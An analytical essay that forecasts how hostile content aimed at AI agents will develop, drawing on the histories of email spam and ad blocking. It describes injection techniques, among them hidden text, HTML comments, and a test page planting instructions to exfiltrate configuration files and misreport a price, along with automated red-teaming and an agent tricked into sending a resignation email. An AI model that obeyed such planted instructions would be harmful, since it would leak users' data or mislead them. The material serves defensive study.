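# Will hostile content aimed at AI agents escalate? Forecasts from the spam and ad-blocking arms races

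## AI agents and the content written to steer them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by reading outside content and using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. For example, a person might ask it to compare hotel prices or summarize the morning's mail. Content aimed at agents is text or markup that someone writes to change what a visiting agent does. It can appear in the pages, emails and documents that the agent reads during a task, and it is meant for the agent rather than the person who assigned the task. Some writers of this content want the agent to send them money or data, some want a recommendation, and some want the agent to leave.

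Agent developers respond to hostile content with training, filters and limits on what an agent may do, and the people who write it adapt in turn. Two earlier internet contests followed a similar pattern, one between mail providers and email spammers, and the other between publishers and the makers of ad blockers, programs that strip advertisements from web pages. The long record of both contests offers a way to forecast how this one will develop.

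### How an agent reads a page

Suppose a user asks an agent when the council empties the bins. The agent fetches the council's page as HTML, which combines the page's text with markup that controls how it is displayed. A program called an extractor pulls out the text and discards most of the markup. The software around the model then adds this text to the model's context, the single sequence of text the model works from, which also contains the user's question and the developer's standing instructions. The model then either answers or calls a tool, for example to open another page or send an email. The tool's output is added to the context, and the cycle repeats.

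Some products have a smaller model summarize the page first, and some agents operate a browser with clicks and keystrokes.

An agent's exposure to planted instructions depends partly on how text is extracted from a page. A browser applies the styling that makes some text invisible, but a simple extractor does not, so words that no human visitor sees can reach the model looking like the rest of the page. Plain text also lacks the structure that would help a model tell an article from a planted command. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, tested this by asking 13 models to summarize pages with planted instructions, using four formats and 5,200 trials. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models when the page came as plain text, but fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% in formats that kept the structure.

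The technique in those trials is indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in outside content so that a model obeys them as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting tool that instructs a model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements. The tool pastes in each candidate's CV as data, but if a candidate has hidden a line in the CV calling for approval, the model may act on it. David C attributes this to the way a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, a process that doesn't inherently separate instructions from data.

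Developers try to separate the sources of text in a model's context. They divide the context into messages with special markers, label each message "user" or "tool", for example, and train the model to rank the user's wishes above anything in a tool's output. In principle, a model could identify the source of any passage from the last genuine marker before it, as Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. But in ordinary training conversations, requests sound like requests and web pages look like web pages. Style and layout therefore also predict the source almost perfectly, and models come to rely on them.

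Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which source the model was attributing a passage to. They then examined 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent followed the hostile instructions, was 2% where confusion about sources was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

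The harm that follows depends on the agent's tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* describes a dangerous combination that Simon Willison, an open-source developer, named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that can only read public pages and talk to its user has little to leak, though it can still give a wrong answer.

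### A test page about bin collections

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) follows one page through the whole sequence. In September 2026, Adrian Saxton briefly published a fake council page about bin collections, then asked the multi-agent system he runs at home about the bins. The page gave plausible details: a year's subscription cost £52, an extra bin cost £40, and collections were on Tuesday for northern households and Thursday for southern ones.

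It also contained six instructions for any AI assistant that read it. Saxton put one each in an HTML comment, a block hidden by the page's styling, white text on a white background, an image's text description, a single-pixel element, and a visible note to AI assistants. Together they called for the agent to write a file, run a command, create a task, email his configuration files to an outside address, start another agent, and report that the subscription was free.

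Two of the six never reached a model because the extractor dropped the comment and the image description. The other four arrived as ordinary page text, in the same form as the collection days.

Saxton asked his question from his phone, through a run set up like his scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. In all three cases, the AI gave the right prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. He checked afterwards and found no new file, task, email or agent.

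Saxton does not rely on that result, because the next page will have different wording and, as he puts it, "a refusal the model chooses is a behaviour, not a control". His control sits outside the model. Only one part of the system may read page text, and it has read-only tools. If any other part reads a page, a small program that runs before every tool call blocks that part from writing, sending or running anything for the rest of the run. He tests the rule by replaying tool calls through it whenever he changes the settings.

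A test of one page with six blunt instructions is weak evidence of how the system would fare against an adaptive attacker, someone who knows the defense and changes the attack until it works. It is better evidence about the reading step, where most of the hidden text got through. The outer control can block tool calls but can't prevent a false answer, which was all that the instruction about the free subscription required.

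### Who writes such content, and why

Hijacking content tries to make an agent act against its user, for example by sending data or money. Its author is typically a criminal, and it doesn't have to be on a website. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks the agent to summarize unread email. One message, from a stranger, leads the agent to forward the user's tax documents. OpenAI also built an automated attacker to look for real weaknesses in its browser agent. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed instructions in a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI used the finding to strengthen the agent.

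Sellers, site owners who want citations and job applicants who want interviews write promotional content to make an agent favor a product, source or person. Khodayari and colleagues found passages of all these kinds, including some calling for only positive reviews. Fraudsters also have a reason to write it. National Trading Standards' *Poisoned AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* describes copies of legitimate shops that appear in AI search results, take payment and deliver nothing. Some receive hundreds of visitors a day from AI recommendations. Users lose money in these cases even though the agent only recommended a shop.

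Deterrent content is material that site owners publish to stop, detect or burden automated visitors. Owners have long used robots.txt, a file that sets out which parts of a site these visitors may read, but agents do not consistently respect it. Some owners now add notices against copying or training. Others ask any AI visitor to include a particular word in its reply, which exposes automated applicants and forum accounts, or lead it to contact an address that only a machine would try. A cruder method is to tell the agent to produce strings of random numbers instead of a useful result. Khodayari and colleagues class this method as offensive, although its targets include scrapers that copy pages in bulk. An instruction to produce nonsense could come from a vandal or from an owner protecting a site, and the wording alone may not show which.

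Two of these motives appear in hiring. Applicants plant praise of themselves for screening software to read, and employers put tests in application forms to catch applicants who use an AI agent to apply.

Someone can plant instructions for an agent on a page they don't own. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* notes that anyone who can post a review, leave a comment or send a calendar invitation can reach an agent. Some instructions written for AI readers are harmless. Saxton came across a vendor's technical documentation that directed AI readers to fetch an index file first, to help with navigation. A filter that removed every instruction to an AI would remove that one too.

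*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, sorts hostile content differently, into six classes based on the part of the agent's operation that each exploits.

| Class | Target | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Commands sit where software reads and people do not look |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted or authoritative wording tilts the agent's conclusions |
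| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False material enters a store or set of examples that the agent draws on |
| Behavioral control | Action | Commands lead the agent to leak data, drop safeguards or start other agents |
| Systemic | Groups of agents | One signal, such as a false financial report, sets off a reaction across many agents |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human supervisor | The agent's output misleads or tires the person who approves its actions |

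The evidence for the six types of trap is uneven. Matija Franklin, the lead author, wrote on X that every type has a documented proof of concept, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*. The paper, however, treats the systemic and human-in-the-loop types as more theoretical and describes attacks on the human supervisor as largely unexplored.

Semantic manipulation matters most for promotional content, because it works without giving the agent a command. A page that calls its product "the industry-standard solution" can shift an agent's summary, but so can many honest advertisements, and there is no clear line between the two. The classification is less useful for deterrent content, because the motives that Franklin and colleagues list are those of businesses seeking endorsements, criminals seeking data and states spreading misinformation. For a forecast, the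 motive of the content's author matters at least as much as the method, since it determines what would make the author stop.

### Forecasting from earlier contests

Forecasting by comparison means picking earlier cases that resemble the new one, working out what caused their outcomes, and checking whether the same causes are present now, a step people tend to skip.

David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an attack in which text entered in a web form runs as a command in the site's database. SQL injection attacks appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010. They are now rare on websites because developers adopted better defaults, above all parameterized queries, which pass input to a database so that it can never run as a command. Language models have no equivalent, so the comparison doesn't imply that prompt injection will decline too. Prompt injection might still follow the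 early history of SQL injection. Companies built databases into their websites before securing them, and David C warns of a similar wave of breaches if they now build models into applications with as little care.

Hijacking and promotional content resemble spam, which is unwanted material that senders distribute to many people at little cost and mail providers sort before the recipients see it. Deterrent content is closer to ad blocking, since both set a site owner against software that acts for the visitor. Two cases are far too few to estimate a probability by counting, but they show which conditions mattered, such as who could filter, what an attack cost, and whether the two sides had anything to trade.

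These comparisons lead to three views. On the containment view, filters run by large intermediaries (agent developers, browsers, mail providers and other firms between author and user) will bring harm down to a low, roughly stable level, though both sides will keep spending. On the settlement view, one side will gain a lasting technical or legal advantage, or the two will reach an agreement. On the escalation view, attackers will keep getting past the defenses, and harm will grow as agents gain users and powers.

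OpenAI comes closest to holding the containment view. In December 2025 it wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", but that a fast cycle of finding attacks and fixing weaknesses could materially reduce the risk. It compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering (manipulating people into giving something away) rather than to spam. Three months later, in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI added that defense cannot rely on filtering inputs alone, because a well-made attack is as hard to detect as a lie. The pure containment view, which relies mainly on filters, is therefore an extrapolation from research on email spam, just as the settlement view is an extrapolation from research on ad blocking.

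Several writers support the escalation view, with qualifications. Franklin and colleagues write of a "persistent arms race", and Ye and colleagues expect one patch after another as long as models judge a speaker by style. David C thinks prompt injection may never be completely fixed, though he warns of breaches only if systems are designed carelessly. None of this establishes that harm must keep rising. Spam was never completely fixed either, and OpenAI is optimistic even though it also admits that prompt injection may never be. The containment and escalation views disagree about whether losses will level off while attacks continue, which depends on how easily attackers can adapt and how much a hijacked agent can do.

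## The view that filters will contain it, as they did email spam

Almost half of the world's email is spam, yet most people see little of it because mail providers filter out nearly all of it. Spammers never gave up, but their contest with the providers reached a steady state in which both sides keep spending and the level of harm no longer changes much. On the containment view, hostile content aimed at agents will follow the same course, and agents will remain useful even though people keep producing it.

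### The advantage of scale

A mail provider with millions of accounts sees a new trick soon after a spammer tries it on a few of them, and can then block it for all the others. So the spammer has to keep developing new tricks and gets less use out of each one.

Agent developers have a similar advantage. OpenAI tests Atlas, its browser agent, with an automated attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks that succeed. The attacker tries a draft attack in a simulator, receives a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the draft several times. Criminals can't see that reasoning and have to work from the agent's visible behavior. The attacker got the agent to carry out harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, using some strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not found. When it found a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained a new version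 of the agent's model against them and gave it to every Atlas user.

OpenAI expects this cycle to make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly". The Decoder objects to OpenAI's comparison of these attacks to online scams, because people can learn to recognize a scam, whereas only the developer can fix an agent. In its view, the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that agents may fall for scams because people do. Spam is the better precedent, because mail providers did most of the work of containing it, with very little help from recipients.

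### How spammers and mail providers adapted

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) describes the history of spam as a cat-and-mouse game between spammers and email providers. Mass commercial posting began in 1994, when two American lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their immigration services in thousands of online discussion groups on Usenet. By 1995, bulk-mail software was on sale that let anyone with a list of addresses send an advertisement to all of them at almost no cost.

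Internet providers closed the accounts of customers who sent spam, so spammers looked for other ways to send it. The slides for *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not To Work* (Clayton and Laurie, 2004) list the "ages of spam" up to that year. The list starts with naive sales staff, followed by disposable dial-up accounts, open relays (mail servers that forward messages for anyone), misconfigured home connections, and viruses that turn a stranger's computer into a mail sender, and it ends with "and doubtless more tomorrow".

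By 1998 mail administrators were sharing blocklists, databases of the internet addresses of machines that had sent spam. When a machine connects to deliver a message, the receiving server looks up its address and can refuse the connection before receiving the message. The check uses few resources, and in 2011 Yahoo rejected 80% of incoming mail by server address, according to Rao and Reiley. But a blocklist can't stop spam from a machine that has never sent it before.

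Learned filters, which became common in the early 2000s, classify a message by its content. A simple one counts how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail. Suppose a drug's name appears in one spam message in 50 but only one ordinary message in 50,000. The name's presence then raises the odds that a message is spam by a factor of 1,000. The filter multiplies the factors for all the words in the message and diverts the message if the result passes a threshold.

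Spammers responded by misspelling the words that filters associated with spam, since the filters had no counts for the new spellings. They also added innocent text to lower the spam score and put their advertisements in images. Each trick worked less well as filters received examples of it, and an odd spelling soon became good evidence of spam. Spammers and filter makers are still adapting to each other. Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025* describes blackmailers who used to scramble their cryptocurrency wallet addresses to get them past filters and have now started putting them in QR codes.

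From 2003, spammers increasingly sent their mail through botnets, networks of infected computers under one operator's remote control. Botnets weakened the blocklists, because the mail now came from a huge number of home and office machines with no record of sending spam. Laurie and Clayton's 2004 paper *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* cites security firms' estimates that MyDoom, a virus that spread in January 2004, had infected between half a million and a million machines. It also reports that at one large British internet provider, spammers were sending an average of 21,000 emails a day through each customer machine they had taken over.

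Sender authentication dealt with a different weakness in email, which lets anyone write any address in the "From" line. Under a standard called SPF, the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) can publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. A second standard, DKIM, adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check. A third, DMARC, lets the owner specify whether receivers should deliver, quarantine or reject mail that fails these checks. Domain owners adopted the standards slowly. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of SPF, cites earlier scans of a million popular domains, in which 37% to 54% had published an SPF list.

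Authentication establishes which domain sent a message, but not whether anyone wants it. A spammer can register a domain and set up all three standards correctly. Authentication still helps because it lets providers give each domain a reputation, which is harder to replace than a machine's address. Spammers therefore took over accounts that already had good reputations. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes a recent fake purchase order sent from a business account at Microsoft that had probably been hijacked. The message passed every authentication check, and Microsoft's own system gave it a low spam score. The text was short and businesslike, and the dangerous link was inside an attached Word document.

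Companies and governments also targeted the sources of spam. A botnet's operator controls it through a small number of servers, and the infected machines stop sending spam if those servers go offline. In March 2011, Microsoft used a US court order to take the Rustock botnet's servers offline, which cut spam by a third, according to Rao and Reiley. One takedown could have such a large effect because the spam trade had become concentrated, as independent spammers with their own online shops gave way to a specialized industry of merchants, botnet operators and advertisers.

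### Why electronic postage failed

Many people hoped to end spam by making email harder to send in bulk. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed in 1992 that a sender's computer should solve a puzzle for every message, a scheme called proof of work. In hashcash, the best-known version, the computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a number, then runs the result through a function that produces a scrambled string. It keeps changing the number until the string starts with enough zeros. This takes the sender many attempts, but the recipient can check the result in one. An ordinary user would barely notice a few seconds of computation per message, while a spammer sending millions of messages would run out of computing time.

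Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. In 2004 a spammer's machine cost at most $1 a day to run. A spammer with 100 machines who wanted a profit of $100 a day therefore needed each machine to bring in $2 a day, which meant sending 40,000 messages per machine at the going rate of 0.005 cents per message. A puzzle that took 2.2 seconds would limit a machine to that number. But spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents, and a shortage of spam could bring that price back. At 0.1 cents, 2,000 messages would bring in the same $2, so the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

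The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists, so a limit of 2,000 was 33 times normal use. But even the best puzzle designs ran four times faster on some computers than on others, and spammers would buy the fast ones. That reduced the margin to a factor of 8.

It shrank further if spammers stole the computing time. If they controlled a million infected machines, cutting spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail would require limiting each machine to 250 messages a day. Every message, including legitimate ones, would then need almost six minutes of computation.

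Real senders also differ widely from the average. Laurie and Clayton examined a weekday's mail from about 50,000 customers of the British provider. Daily limits at four or eight times the average would have stopped between 0.6% and 1.6% of legitimate senders. Hourly limits would have affected between 5% and 13%, because people send mail in bursts while a spammer's machine runs all day. Laurie and Clayton concluded that the scheme was unworkable if applied to every email. According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers had made it unusable.

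Electronic postage required every sender to solve computational puzzles, and attackers could solve them with stolen computing resources. Blocklists and filters worked better because they used what providers knew about particular senders and messages. Laurie and Clayton's analysis also applies to other uses of these puzzles against attackers, including proposals to meter website visits.

### Spam in 2025 and 2026

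After three decades of filtering, spammers still send an enormous amount of email. Kaspersky, a security company, classed 44.99% of the world's email in 2025 as spam, down 2.28 percentage points from 2024, though the share rose to 49.26% in the last quarter. Laurie and Clayton quote a filtering company's estimate of 65% for June 2004. The two companies measured different streams of mail, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but spammers plainly still find spam worthwhile.

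Very little spam reaches people who use a good filter. In May 2026, Răileanu and Luca sent 97,781 spam messages and 1,177 legitimate ones through 11 filtering products over 16 days, in a regular test by the security publication Virus Bulletin.

| Product | Spam caught | Phishing caught | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight best products | 99.90% to 99.99% | 99.84% to 99.99% | None |
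| Zoho Mail | 99.39% | 99.52% | None |
| Rspamd Premium | 92.96% | 94.14% | 0.17% |
| Rspamd (open source) | 68.01% | 54.81% | 3.31% |

The phishing column covers messages that link to a phishing or malware site. Phishing is fraud in which a message or website poses as a trusted organization to get passwords or money. The best products missed between about 12 and 100 messages out of almost 98,000, while the free one missed nearly a third. Spam is therefore contained for people who buy filtering or get it from a large provider, but not for a small operator with basic tools.

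The published scores probably overstate the industry's performance, since the results for half of the products tested are not public. The sample of legitimate mail is also small, at 1,177 messages. A product that wrongly blocked one message in 1,000 would still have about a 30% chance of making no errors on it.

Google gives a similar figure for Gmail. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, wrote that Gmail stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. At that rate, at most about 15 million a day would get through. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, according to Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, so the average user would receive at most one unwanted message every five or six months. Many Gmail users would dispute that, and the result depends on what Google counts as spam.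 Wen also credits a new language model with blocking 20% more spam, but the reported 99.9% rate was the same in both years, so it is too coarse to show improvements of this kind.

Filters have sometimes lost ground. In a test reported by Virus Bulletin (2013), nine of 19 products missed at least twice the share of spam they had previously. More than half missed at least 10% of a set of phishing emails. The best products now miss less than 0.2% of such emails, so the setback didn't last.

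Large providers can also impose rules on senders. From February 2024, Google required anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to authenticate them, offer one-click unsubscribe and stay below a set rate of spam complaints. Yahoo backed the same changes. Dark Reading's *Time to Get Strict With DMARC* reports that the number of domains with a valid DMARC record rose 60% in two months, and that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion by the autumn. Google introduced the penalties gradually. Its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* describes temporary limits on mail that fails the checks, and Lilley (2025), writing for an email security vendor, reported that permanent rejections would follow from November 2025.

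Two large receivers quickly changed the behavior of millions of senders, but most senders did only what the rules required. In late 2024, fewer than 14% of domains with a DMARC record were set to have receivers quarantine or reject mail that failed the checks, down from 18% a year earlier, because companies feared losing legitimate messages. Spammers can authenticate their mail too, so a drop in unauthenticated mail doesn't mean an equal drop in spam.

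Phishing, the more harmful kind of message, has not declined. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry coalition that counts phishing sites, recorded 3.76 million attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, according to its *Phishing Activity Trends Report*. There were 1,069,681 attacks in the second quarter of 2026, 10.1% more than in the first, and APWG (2026) found that June was the worst month since April 2023. Phishing is in a steady state, with the number of attacks moving up and down without a clear trend.

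Spammers' current methods matter for agents because spammers increasingly place hostile text inside messages from reputable services. In one of Răileanu and Luca's examples, a criminal wrote a false warning about a suspended web domain in a support ticket on Jira, a widely used business tool, and Jira sent it out as a normal notification. Kaspersky found spammers doing much the same with Google Forms. Others created an organization on OpenAI's platform, put a fraudulent link in its name, and invited their victims to join. OpenAI's servers delivered the link in a genuine invitation.

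The sender's reputation doesn't help filters in these cases, because the sender really is Google or OpenAI. Nor does a website's reputation help them catch a review or comment planted on a trustworthy site. Agents will constantly encounter hostile content from trusted sources like these.

### Search engines and hidden text

Email arrives whether or not the recipient wants it, whereas an agent fetches a web page because a link, a search result or its user led it there. An agent that reads an inbox receives the same messages a person would and benefits from the mail provider's filter. When an agent browses the web, it is more like a search engine, which also reads pages for people who will never see most of them.

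Search engines have long had to deal with spam too. Early ones ranked pages largely by the words on them, so site owners repeated popular search terms many times in white text on a white background, which the search engine's program read but visitors couldn't see. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, notes that the same white-on-white text has now appeared in a US court filing as a prompt injection. (SEO, or search engine optimization, is the business of getting pages to rank higher.) The hidden text on Saxton's page about bin collections works in the same way as both.

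Search companies learned to detect hidden text and penalize pages that used it. Google, founded in 1998, relied heavily on links from other sites to rank pages, because a page's owner could not write those links into the page. Spammers built networks of sites that linked to one another, and search engines learned to discount those links. Some spammers turned to cloaking, serving one version of a page to the search engine's program and another to human visitors. A site can do the same to agents, so a safety check that visits the page under a different identity may find nothing wrong.

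This history supports the containment view in two ways. An attacker has to get an agent to visit a hostile page, and a search engine that ranks the page low will keep most agents away. A business can also lose most of its visitors if a search engine removes it from the results, so the threat of a penalty discourages ordinary companies from writing hidden promotional content. The threat is much less of a deterrent to criminals who can quickly register another domain.

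In other respects the web is harder to filter than email. Spammers send the same message many times, which helps filters detect it, but a single comment on a popular page can reach thousands of agents. Mail filters also learn from people who press the "report spam" button. Someone who asks an agent to compare hotels sees only the answer, so nobody reports the planted sentence that changed it. Agent developers have to find their own examples of attacks, which is one reason OpenAI built a program to generate them.

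Promotional content is even harder to filter because it is difficult to distinguish from honest advertising. After search engines began to penalize hidden keywords, much of the effort to influence rankings moved into visible text in ordinary language. Promotional content aimed at agents is likely to shift the same way.

### What a miss costs

The most serious objection to the comparison with spam concerns the cost of a miss. A person who receives a spam message deletes it within seconds. An agent that follows a hijacking message could forward private documents or, in an example given by Fortune (2025), drain someone's bank account. The expected loss depends on three quantities:

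expected loss = hostile items met × share that get through × loss from each one

A leak rate that people hardly notice with spam could be unacceptable for agents that handle money. In an invented example, a person is sent 20 spam messages a day and a filter stops 99.9% of them. About seven get through in a year, and at five seconds each they waste a little over half a minute. If an agent meets one hijacking attempt a week and also resists 99.9% of them, it will be hijacked about once every 19 years. Across a million users, that is 52,000 hijackings a year, and if each costs $1,000, the total is $52 million.

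Assuming a fixed leak rate also favors the defense. Spam filters block 99.9% of spam even though spammers have been trying to evade them for decades. An agent that resists 99.9% of a fixed set of test attacks may do much worse against an attacker who adapts.

The objection does overstate the difference, because email also carries attacks that can empty a bank account. A few phishing messages get past every filter, and people still use email. But a phishing message has to persuade a person to click a link, enter a password or approve a payment, and most recipients don't. The recipient's judgment is therefore a second barrier, after the filter. When an agent reads the message and has permission to act on it, that second barrier is the model's judgment, which the message was written to defeat.

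Supporters of containment can reply that developers also control the third quantity in the formula, the loss from a miss, because they can limit an agent's powers. Such limits reduce losses even if just as many attacks get through. If the agent in the example could spend no more than $20 without its user's approval, the loss from each theft would fall from $1,000 to $20. To reduce expected losses as much by filtering alone, the developer would have to raise the agent's resistance from 99.9% to 99.998%.

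Some of these limits already exist. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT's agent has a "logged out mode", in which it works without the user's account credentials, and a "Watch Mode" intended to keep users alert and in control on sensitive sites. OpenAI's agents are also designed to ask for confirmation before certain important steps, such as making a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI recommends the logged-out mode whenever a task doesn't require an account, and advises users to give narrow instructions. A planted message can much more easily misdirect an agent told to review all incoming email and take "whatever action is needed" than an agent told to find one invoice.

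Each limit makes the agent less useful. An agent that isn't logged in can't answer the user's mail, and one that asks for approval at every step saves little time. Users who see dozens of harmless requests may also start approving requests without reading them. A spending cap doesn't protect confidential documents, which can't be recalled once leaked. The Decoder doubts that people can justify using agents for banking or confidential files until developers fix the underlying flaw, and is skeptical of automated shopping for the same reason.

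The spam precedent therefore applies best to agents with few powers. If an agent only reads public pages and reports back, an occasional missed attack is tolerable, as it is with email, although the user may still get bad advice. For an agent with access to money or private files, a filter as good as Gmail's would not be enough by itself. Containment would then also depend on limiting the agent's powers so that the attacks that get through do tolerable damage, even as competition and convenience push developers to expand those powers.

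## The view that it will end in an advantage or a settlement, as with ad blocking

Mail providers and spammers have nothing to trade, so their contest could level off but never end in a deal. Publishers and people who block ads could reach one, because the reader wants the article, the publisher wants to earn money from it, and both lose if the reader goes elsewhere. However, one detailed forecast from 2017 was that users would gain a lasting advantage instead.

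### Filter lists and disguised ads

An ad blocker, usually a browser extension, follows a filter list, which is a long set of rules that volunteers maintain. Some rules stop the browser from contacting known ad servers, and others hide any part of a page whose name suggests an ad, such as "Ad3Right". A publisher can get around a rule by moving the ad to a new address or renaming its container, and the volunteers then write another rule. Storey, Reisman and colleagues (2017), in *The Future of Ad Blocking*, counted about 660 changes a month in 2015 to EasyList, the best-known list. That year, volunteers added some 21,600 rules and removed about 10,000.

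In August 2016 Facebook rewrote its pages so that filter rules could not distinguish the containers of ads from those of ordinary posts. Adblock Plus, one of the most popular blockers, had new rules within days, and Facebook changed its pages again. Disguising the ads contributed to a 22% rise in Facebook's desktop advertising revenue, worth about $1 billion a year, while desktop use was falling.

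### Four states instead of endless escalation

Storey and colleagues argued, contrary to what most observers expected, that this kind of exchange couldn't escalate forever, because the two sides have only a few kinds of move. In their model, a user and a website are always in one of four states.

| State | What the user gets | Moves that lead out of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ads visible | The page with ads | The user installs or improves a blocker (to 2) |
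| 2. Ads blocked | The page without ads | The publisher disguises the ads (to 1) or detects the blocker (to 3) |
| 3. Blocker detected | A request to turn the blocker off, or a locked page | The user hides the blocker (to 2) or disables the detector (to 4) |
| 4. Ads and detector blocked | The page without ads | The publisher disguises the detector (to 3) |

The user is ahead in states 2 and 4, and the publisher in states 1 and 3. The six moves form three small arms races: publishers disguise ads and blockers try to recognize them, publishers try to detect blockers and blockers try to hide, and publishers disguise their detectors and blockers try to disable them. There is no fifth state, because a blocker can rewrite the publisher's code but the publisher's code can't rewrite the blocker. Each small race could go on for a long time, but it is narrow enough for an analyst to ask which side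 has the lasting advantage.

Storey and colleagues expected users to come out ahead, partly because the US Federal Trade Commission requires advertisers to make paid ads clearly recognizable to consumers, and the European Union has similar rules. Much of the industry also puts a standard icon, called AdChoices, on ads that are based on a person's browsing. A blocker could therefore ignore a page's markup and look for what a person would look for, such as the word "Sponsored", an approach Storey and colleagues called perceptual ad blocking. To defeat it, a publisher would have to make the label harder for people to recognize too, which risks breaking the law, whereas it can defeat a filter rule just by moving an ad.

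Their prototype, Ad-Highlighter, found all 50 ads in a sample from Facebook and 208 of 212 AdChoices ads on news sites, with three false alarms. It can't find unlabeled ads, though, and 37 of 173 ads in another sample had no label. Storey and colleagues expected the unlabeled share to fall as the industry matured.

They also had a technical reason to expect users to have the advantage. A browser gives an extension more privilege than it gives a web page's code, so the extension can control what that code detects. Their extension used a method from rootkits, malicious programs that hide by falsifying the information an operating system reports. It covered each ad with a blank box and altered 40 browser functions so that scripts on the page could not detect the boxes. It blocked the ads on 50 sites known for detecting blockers, and none of them detected it. The method does not stop tracking,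 because the browser still has to download the ads, and the trackers that come with them keep working. If the browser did not request the ads, the publisher's server could detect the blocker.

Disabling detectors was less promising. Storey and colleagues disabled them on all 50 sites, but the sites used 40 different detection methods, so a blocker's developers would have had to keep writing new countermeasures. The researchers concluded that hiding the blocker was the user's best hope.

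The forecast assumed that users control their browsers completely, and Storey and colleagues acknowledged that a browser company that depends on advertising revenue might not cooperate. They named friendly browsers and a favorable legal climate as the two factors that could give users the advantage. They judged that American suits against the makers of blockers would probably fail, and that if American law allowed blocking, no other country could realistically stop people from adopting it.

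### Publishers learn to detect blockers

Detecting a blocker is simple. The page includes bait, such as an empty box named "banner_ads", and a script checks whether the box is still there after the page loads. If it has vanished or shrunk to nothing, the visitor is using a blocker.

Nithyanand, Khattak and colleagues (2016), in *Adblocking and Counter-Blocking*, found scripts that detect ad blockers on at least 6.7% of the 5,000 most popular websites. The scripts came from 12 domains, several of them belonging to advertising companies. At least one of three popular extensions already blocked half of the scripts. Iqbal, Shafiq and Qian (2017), in *The Ad Wars*, tested two filter lists that volunteers write to counter such scripts. One list had rules that matched 8.7% of the top 5,000 sites and the other only 0.4%, but the first had received no updates since November 2016.

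These counts were too low. Zhu, Hu and colleagues, in *Measuring and Disrupting Anti-Adblockers Using Differential Execution Analysis*, visited each site with and without an ad blocker and compared which branches of its code ran. This method exposes a detector even if the page looks the same to the visitor. They found detectors on 30.5% of the top 10,000 sites. Of 1,000 detecting sites they checked by hand, more than 90% did nothing a visitor could see. Some substituted other ads, and some only reported the number of blockers to the publisher.

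Visible reactions were rarer still across the wider web. *Detecting Anti Ad-blockers in the Wild*, by Mughees, Qian and Shafiq, found them on the homepages of only 686 of the top 100,000 sites. Publishers had evidently learned to detect blockers but seldom locked readers out. Competition is a likely reason, since a reader locked out of one site can often find the same news on another. Storey and colleagues had used the same argument to explain why publishers don't make visitors watch a video and answer questions about it before reading an article.

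Websites continued to ask visitors to turn off their ad blockers. *From Blocking to Breaking* (2024), a study of how ad blockers affect websites, collected examples of pages that did so.

### Attacks on visual ad blockers

Perceptual ad blocking, which recognizes ads or ad labels by their appearance, was supposed to settle the race over disguised ads. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) tested seven programs of this kind. Two were the components that Ad-Highlighter used to match images and read text. Others were neural networks, including two built to imitate a network that Adblock Plus was training to find ads in screenshots.

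The attacks use adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that people barely notice but that cause a program to misclassify them. The attacker starts with an ad that the program recognizes, calculates which small pixel changes would most reduce the program's confidence that the image is an ad, applies them, and repeats until the confidence falls below the program's threshold. Tramèr and colleagues fooled all seven programs.

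A publisher wouldn't need to repeat this work for every ad. In one attack, Tramèr and colleagues tiled an almost transparent 20-kilobyte pattern across the whole page. They tested it on 20 screenshots from sites they had not used to make the pattern, and it hid every ad from the program. Another attack added a harmless-looking footer that the program misclassified as an ad on 19 of the 20 pages, which would let the publisher detect the blocker.

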